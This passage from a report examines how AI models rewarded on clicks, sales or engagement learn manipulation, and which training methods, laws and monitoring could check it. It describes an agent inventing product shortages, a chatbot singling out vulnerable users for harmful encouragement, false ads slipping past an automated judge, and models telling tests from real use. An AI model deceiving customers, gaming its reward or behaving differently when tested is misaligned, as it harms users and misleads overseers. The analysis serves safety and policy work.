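| Aggressive | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

A minimum average helpfulness of 1.4 would have ruled out the aggressive version but allowed the moderate one, which already said "bye" nearly three times as often as the baseline. A limit of 12% on safety violations would have ruled out both. A threshold can only catch problems that affect what it measures, and a fault in one reply in fifty can leave an average almost unchanged.

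Requiring only an average score can also let a model deliberately trade honesty for reward. If the honesty score only has to average 0.9, the model in the ad example can show the false ad in one view out of eleven and the accurate one in the rest. It would earn the most by showing the false ad to the people most likely to fall for it. Williams and colleagues found this pattern in their chatbot, which singled out the 2% of users who rewarded harmful encouragement.

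*Every Sample Counts* (2026) describes how to fine-tune language models with a constraint that applies, with some tolerance, to each example instead of to the average. One application is training a model to follow ordinary requests but refuse every harmful one. The method uses fixed examples, so applying it to rewards from live users would take further work.

*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes training a model to maximize a weighted sum of the objectives that developers are willing to trade against each other, while requiring its scores on the others to reach set minimums. Training procedures of this type usually give each minimum a weight that rises while the model falls short and drops once it complies. At any moment the model is still training on a weighted sum, so developers have to check that the finished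 version meets the minimums.

Even a threshold on every reply is only as good as the score behind it. Suppose an automatic judge catches 98% of false ads. If the model tries 100 different false ads during training, the chance that at least one gets past the judge is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

An ad that fools the judge gets full credit for its clicks, so training will make such ads more common. Until they are common, the judge's overall accuracy may look unchanged, because it was measured on ads that weren't selected for fooling it. A threshold for honesty also gives a model no reason to exceed it, and it misses ads that mislead without stating anything false. The AI judges that Williams and colleagues used as filters failed partly because borderline conversations still got through.

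A simpler precaution is to give behavior a smaller role, as Meta did with the later chatbots in *CharacterFlywheel*, whose main reward came from annotators' comparisons. Seven of the eight versions released to the public still beat the baseline on engagement in week-long tests, with gains of up to 8.8% in the number of people engaged and up to 19.4% in how much they engaged. But Meta checked each version against the engagement of real users, and the annotators had ranked replies by how engaging they were. Using annotators' judgments gives little protection if they are judging whether a reply will keep people talking.

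### Surveys and later satisfaction

A company can also ask people later whether an interaction helped them. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that providers of language models should offer at least one mode trained on such results, including whether users regret a decision and whether they are making progress toward their goals. They have in mind conversations about relationships, habits and hard choices, where the most welcome answer is often not the most useful.

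Companies seldom train AI on delayed outcomes, partly because it is hard to tell which reply caused them. Suppose a customer receives 50 replies from an assistant over a month and then reports in a survey that she regrets a purchase. One false claim may be to blame, but her report counts equally against all 50 replies. Identifying the reply that mattered takes many such reports, and few people answer surveys. Developers therefore tend to use signals that are plentiful and immediate.

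The people who answer a survey may also differ from those who don't. If 70% of customers are satisfied, and 10% of the satisfied customers respond but only 4% of the dissatisfied ones do, the survey will show about 85% satisfaction. A model trained on that figure could improve it by helping people or by driving unhappy customers away before the survey reaches them. Counting everyone who leaves as dissatisfied would remove the benefit of driving them away, but it would also penalize the model for customers who left because they had what they needed.

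Developers can simulate the outcome of an assistant's advice instead of waiting for it. Liang and colleagues, whose hindsight ratings reduced regret among shoppers, ran the most direct test of delayed satisfaction on language models. They trained assistants for shopping, restaurant recommendations and course advice, using 10,000 comparisons for each, with a larger language model playing the customer. When the simulated customer rated the assistant immediately, satisfaction rose during training while the actual value of the advice fell. Both rose when the customer rated the assistant in hindsight, after seeing the simulated outcome.

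The benefit partly carried over to other tasks. On a published set of tests for made-up information, the average score of a model trained only on shopping improved from 0.44 to 0.50 with hindsight ratings and fell to 0.43 with immediate ones. On a measure of sycophancy where lower is better, the score improved slightly with hindsight ratings, from 0.685 to 0.667, and worsened to 0.700 with immediate ones.

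The test with real people was fairly narrow. Participants could ask about one required feature and the price, and they received answers the models had written in advance. Those who bought something then learned whether it met the requirement, while the others received no further information. A hindsight rating of this kind therefore can't lower an assistant's score for talking someone out of a good purchase. The booking assistant in the earlier simulation did something similar when it talked users out of trips it had failed to book. Liang and colleagues also tested a version in which the simulated customer learned about all the products. This fixes the problem but gives the customer information that real shoppers rarely get.

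Anderson and colleagues want their proposed mode to be optional, partly to avoid paternalism. Users would choose whether the assistant should carry out requests, think a problem through with them or challenge them. The assistant would have to give reasons for disagreeing, and users could overrule it. This answers the objection that a company shouldn't decide what is good for people, but those who depend most on a flattering chatbot may be the least likely to choose one that challenges them. Anderson and colleagues have not built or tested such a mode. They point out that companies earn money from continued use even when a user would be better off using the product less.

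## Safeguards outside training: monitoring, company policy and law

Suppose an online shop trains an AI sales agent by rewarding it for purchases, and the agent learns to invent shortages, as in the false stock notice discussed earlier, although nobody asked it to. A safeguard outside training could target the goal the shop trained the agent to pursue, what the agent tells customers, or what happens to them afterwards. Rules about the goal are hard to enforce because outsiders rarely know what a developer rewarded. Rules about what the agent tells customers avoid that problem, but someone still has to notice the false claim.

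### Promises about the training goal

OpenAI has made the most specific public statements about what it optimizes for. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says OpenAI cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. The company also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) states more directly, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT."

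Training a model to bring people back the next day would be consistent with both statements, even if some people returned out of dependence or loneliness. Neither statement lists the signals that OpenAI uses as rewards.

There is some evidence that OpenAI acts on these aims. It withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update, and it added reminders to take a break during long sessions, which any user can see. It also says it changed how it uses feedback and is improving how it measures long-term usefulness, but outsiders can't check either claim because OpenAI gave no details of the change and no measurements.

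Advertising makes the promises harder to interpret. OpenAI says that it optimizes ChatGPT's answers for helpfulness and that ads don't influence them. But the system that chooses the ads does optimize for behavior. According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* (2026), advertisers can pay for views or optimize for clicks or conversions. The system uses the current conversation and, if the user allows personalization, other signals from their use of ChatGPT.

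This doesn't contradict the promise, since the ads appear below the answers. But a system that predicts conversions could learn that people buy more readily when they are anxious or short of money, and show them more ads at those times. OpenAI's *Ad policies* partly address this by listing grief, loneliness and serious financial hardship among the sensitive contexts. The protection depends on recognizing such a context from the conversation, but a lonely person's conversation may show no sign of loneliness, for example if they only ask for a recipe.

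OpenAI also expects that people will soon be able to ask an ad questions before they buy. Such an ad would be a sales agent, and a promise about ChatGPT's own answers might not cover it. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, asks how users could trust a model trained to generate advertising revenue. OpenAI has ruled out such training for ChatGPT's answers, but nobody outside the company can verify that it doesn't happen.

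*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its model, Claude, to behave, and states that it plays a crucial role in training. It tells Claude not to encourage engagement or reliance that isn't in a person's genuine interest. It also prohibits businesses that build products on Claude from turning it against their own users, such as by creating false urgency, so an agent that followed these instructions would not invent a shortage.

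The constitution describes intended behavior, though, and does not disclose what Anthropic rewards. Anthropic's *Protecting well-being of users* offers some evidence of results through the company's own tests of sycophancy and of conversations about suicide and self-harm. Such tests are useful, but standard sycophancy tests missed the simulated chatbot that gave harmful encouragement only to the most vulnerable 2% of users.

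If a company keeps a promise not to train on clicks, its model can't learn manipulation from clicks, but the promise doesn't bind anyone else. The shop in the example could still train an open model on its own sales.

### Laws about the training goal

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document what they designed each model to optimize for. They must give this documentation to the European Commission's AI Office on request but don't have to publish it. A shop that lightly retrains someone else's model would usually have no such duty. Chatbot providers must also make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, but a shopper who knows this still may not know that the agent was rewarded for sales.

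China has gone further in regulating what services are designed to do. At the end of 2025 it published draft rules for human-like AI services. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the draft as targeting addiction and other psychological harms. The final rules took effect on July 15, 2026. They prohibit providers from designing services to replace real social interaction, control users' psychology or induce addiction, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

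A ban on designing for addiction might not cover a company that designed only for retention but caused addiction. But the rules also prohibit inducing emotional dependence and using emotional manipulation to push users into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests. These provisions concern what the service does, so they could apply to behavior that nobody planned. In most cases, providers also need separate consent to train on sensitive personal information from users' conversations, which restricts the data available for behavior-based training, at least for companion apps.

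The rules cover services that provide ongoing emotional interaction and explicitly exclude customer service, so they would not apply to the shop's agent. The maximum fine is 200,000 yuan, or about $30,000, which a large app could easily earn back from a slight rise in retention. The power to suspend new registrations or order a provider to stop the service is a much stronger deterrent.

### Laws about what customers see

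The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 already prohibits misleading consumers about a product's availability, for example by inventing a shortage, if this is likely to affect their decisions. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which UPC, a Hungarian cable company, had given a customer the wrong end date for his billing period when he wanted to cancel. The court held that giving false information to a single consumer could breach the directive, even if the error was unintentional.

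This legal approach works well for a model that learned to lie by itself, because the authorities would not have to show how it learned or what anyone intended. They would only need the agent's message and the shop's stock records. However, the message would be hard to find among millions of private conversations, which may all be worded differently.

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from designing or operating interfaces that deceive or manipulate their users, but it would add little here. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the article applies only to online platforms and excludes practices already covered by the 2005 directive or by data protection law. A shop that sells its own goods is not an online platform, so the article would not cover it.

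On November 11, 2026, the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) to close this gap. It would replace the 2005 directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. Neither the European Parliament nor the Council has taken a position yet. If they adopt it as proposed, it will apply 12 months after it enters into force.

Article 10 would extend the ban on deceptive and manipulative interfaces to every trader with an online interface. It covers designs that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", so it would not require proof of intent. The proposal also contains a blacklist of practices that are unfair in all circumstances. Dolejš (2026), in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, counts ten dark patterns on it, including creating an impression of scarcity and presenting refusal as the wrong choice. The Brussels Times' *EU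 unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026) mentions false claims that a product is almost sold out.

The main change for the shop would be in enforcement. The Commission could itself investigate widespread infringements across the EU and impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. It could also add new dark patterns to the blacklist without a new law. That would help if models found tactics that nobody had listed, although the Commission would first have to recognize them.

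The proposal also bears on chatbots that try to keep people talking. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) points out that the proposal would confirm that continuing to use a service is a "transactional decision". Misleading someone into staying could then be unfair in the same way as misleading them into buying. A companion app's "I want to say one more thing" might fall under this rule, but an authority would have to decide whether the line was manipulative or just chatty.

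Another part of the proposal deals with "addictive design". Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) write in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that this term had never before appeared in the operative provisions of an EU legislative text. Users would be able to turn off addictive features, according to Stanciuc's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). A leaked draft also covered AI systems that prolong conversations by simulating relationships, according to Eastmoney's *欧盟拟向"成瘾设计"开刀* (2026).

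The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), a think tank, objects to the whole category. It argues that social media addiction is not a recognized disorder, that the Commission has no clinical evidence that these features cause addiction, and that a definition based on "excessive" use could apply to books and television. The criticism of the label is fair, and the research on chatbots described earlier also found too little evidence to speak of addiction. The argument is weaker against an off switch, since people can reasonably want to turn off autoplay without having a disorder.

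An off switch works better for autoplay than for a habit a model learned in training. Autoplay is a separate piece of software that a company can disable, but a model's tendency to prolong goodbyes is spread through its weights. The company would have to train it out or offer a second version of the model.

### American cases and laws

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC)'s case against Amazon shows how authorities can act against a manipulative sales process without a law about AI. The FTC sued in 2023, alleging that Amazon had enrolled people in its Prime subscription without their consent and deliberately made it hard to cancel. It also alleged that executives had slowed or rejected simpler designs because those designs would reduce revenue. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion, including $1.5 billion for refunds, without admitting wrongdoing. It also had to provide a clear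 button for declining Prime and an easy way to cancel.

The FTC relied partly on a law about online subscriptions that requires clear terms, informed consent and a simple way to stop the charges. A company can violate these requirements whether a designer or a model created the sales process. But civil penalties require that the company knew, or should have known, that it was breaking the rules. Internal messages about lost revenue are useful evidence of that. If a model had learned the same process from clicks, there might be no such messages, and the best evidence would be the company's own test results.

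California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, is narrower. Operators must tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could think otherwise, and must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. If they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user to take a break at least every three hours. An earlier version of the bill would also have required operators to take steps against unpredictable rewards that encourage people to use a chatbot more, but legislators removed that requirement.

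The final law would therefore do little about a chatbot that learned to use guilt or curiosity to keep adults from leaving. *价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026), which compares the Chinese draft with laws in California and New York, describes the American approach as procedural. That approach leaves the relationship to the user's choice and intervenes mainly to prevent suicide and self-harm. China's rules address the learned habit more directly by requiring providers to end the service promptly when a user asks to leave and forbidding them to obstruct the exit by continuing the conversation.

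### The AI Act and the invented shortage

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act has prohibited certain manipulative AI systems since February 2025. Goodwin (2025), a law firm, notes that chatbots and customer service assistants face minimal obligations under the Act unless they engage in explicitly manipulative practices. Article 5 is therefore the part most likely to matter to the shop. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* stresses that the prohibition applies only to systems that meet all of its conditions.

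| Condition | The agent that invents a shortage |
|---|---|
| Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it | Met, because the shop uses the agent |
| The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Probably met, because the stock claim is false |
| The objective or the effect is to materially distort people's behavior | Met if the claim leads a substantial number of shoppers to buy |
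| The technique appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision, and they decide as they otherwise would not have | Probably met for shoppers who bought because of the claim |
| This causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm | Usually not met for ordinary goods |

The word "purposefully" seems to create a loophole for a model that nobody told to deceive. Lawyers read the Commission's February 2025 guidelines differently on this point. DLA Piper (2025) concludes that they don't require a human intent to deceive, only that the system uses the techniques. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) reads them as requiring the provider or deployer to intend significant harm when the techniques are manipulative.

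DLA Piper's reading is more convincing because, under the Act's preamble, intent to cause significant harm is not necessary if the harm results from the manipulative practice. The law firm Freshfields also emphasizes that either an objective or an effect is enough. But the guidelines are not binding, and the Court of Justice has final authority to interpret the Act.

The shop's A/B tests could help prove the effect. If shoppers who saw the stock claim bought 20% more often than those who saw the same message without it, the claim changed what people did. The test would not identify which shoppers the claim swayed, but the Act also covers distorting the behavior of a group.

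The main obstacle is the requirement of significant harm, which according to Freshfields can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. Someone who buys a €40 lamp a day earlier than she would have has hardly suffered significant harm, especially if she likes the lamp. The harm would probably be significant if the agent sold expensive loans and had learned to use false deadlines on people behind on their rent.

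Small losses spread over many people fall between these cases. If the agent costs each of a million shoppers €5, the total loss is €5 million. The Act refers to harm to a person or a group of persons, so one could argue that such losses should be added together, but the Act doesn't settle this. Akbulut and colleagues chose to measure effects well below the Act's threshold, partly because minor harm to individuals could amount to serious harm to a society.

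Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* puts the maximum fine for a violation at €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but describes enforcement as highly fragmented. For an ordinary shop, older consumer law is the better safeguard because it prohibits false claims even when they don't cause significant harm.

### Testing for manipulation before release

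Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy for handling severe risks, has covered harmful manipulation since September 2025. Its threshold concerns models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale. The experiments by Akbulut and colleagues expand on the tests the company reported for Gemini 3 Pro under this framework.

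These tests measure what happens to people, which most companies don't do before a release. They would still miss the invented shortage, because a false stock notice falls far below the severity threshold, and because the shop's later training could give the agent behaviors that the original model didn't have when DeepMind tested it.

The framework is also largely voluntary. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. They note that most efforts to manage risk remain voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to make some of them legal requirements. They also warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes pre-release test results less reliable.

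### Monitoring people after release

Monitoring can catch unintended manipulation because nobody has to guess the tactic in advance. The most informative method is a long-running control group, in which a random share of users gets no agent, or an older one, for months. Twitter kept such a group when it introduced its ranked feed, leaving about 1% of users with a chronological one. Researchers later used that group to measure which politicians the algorithm favored.

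A shop could use a control group to find out whether customers regret the additional purchases. Suppose it randomly assigns 100,000 visitors to each of two groups, with these invented results:

| | No agent | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 3,000 | 3,600 |
| Returned purchases | 150 | 270 |
| Return rate | 5% | 7.5% |

An increase from 5% to 7.5% doesn't look alarming. But the agent added 600 purchases and 120 returns, so the return rate among the added purchases is

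(270 − 150) / (3,600 − 3,000) = 20%

That is four times the normal rate. The calculation assumes the agent doesn't affect whether people return things they would have bought anyway. Without a control group, the shop would see only the 7.5% and might blame the season or a faulty product.

Returns would not reveal every false claim. A shopper who hurried to buy the "last" lamp may be happy with it and never learn that there were hundreds more. The shop can check such claims against its stock records. It still needs to track returns, because stock records can't reveal that an agent pressured someone without saying anything false.

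Javo has the most complete published monitoring of this kind among the commercial systems described earlier. OpenAI's reports to advertisers list views, clicks, spending and conversions, but not returns, complaints or regret. Advertisers can look up their own returns, but OpenAI would need that information to find out whether its system was choosing ads that people later regretted acting on.

Some monitoring covers only conversations. Anthropic has studied on a large scale how people use Claude for emotional support, and says it wants to avoid AI systems that exploit users' emotions to increase engagement or revenue. Researchers can tell from a conversation's text whether someone's mood seems to improve by the end, but not whether they see their friends less often six months later.

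Chinese law requires something closer to monitoring. Providers of human-like AI services must submit a safety assessment before launch, and again when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active ones. The assessment covers how long people use the service, their ages, how the provider handles complaints, and how it protects minors and elderly people. Provincial authorities review the reports each year. But the published summary of the rules mentions no control group, and long use alone doesn't show whether a chatbot caused dependence or attracted people who were already lonely.

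### Results for vulnerable users

An average can hide serious harm to a small group. Suppose 1% of users normally complain, and a new model raises this to 11% among the 2% of users who are most vulnerable, without affecting anyone else. The overall complaint rate becomes

0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 11% = 1.2%

A company would need about 43,000 users in each group to detect the overall change reliably, but only about 90 in each group if it looked at the vulnerable users separately. Even 90 may be too few, because people who depend on a chatbot may be reluctant to complain about it.

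A company can report separate results for vulnerable users only if it knows who they are. The Digital Fairness Act would restrict some personalized pricing and advertising aimed at minors or vulnerable people, but traders would not have to process additional personal data to identify them. This protects privacy, but a model can still detect signs of loneliness or debt in a conversation and respond to them, even when the company's records show only an account number.

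One way around this is to group users by how the model treats them. The company could look for conversations in which the model suddenly becomes more flattering or more urgent, then compare complaints, returns and later use after those conversations with the same measures after other conversations. The company would need a reliable way to detect the change in tone, but not a list of vulnerable people.

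A company should keep some of the measures it tracks out of the reward. An agent penalized for returns could learn to talk customers out of returning things, and the return rate would then fall even though customers regretted their purchases just as often. Cursor noticed that its programming model was avoiding risky edits because it tracked the rate of editing separately from the reward.
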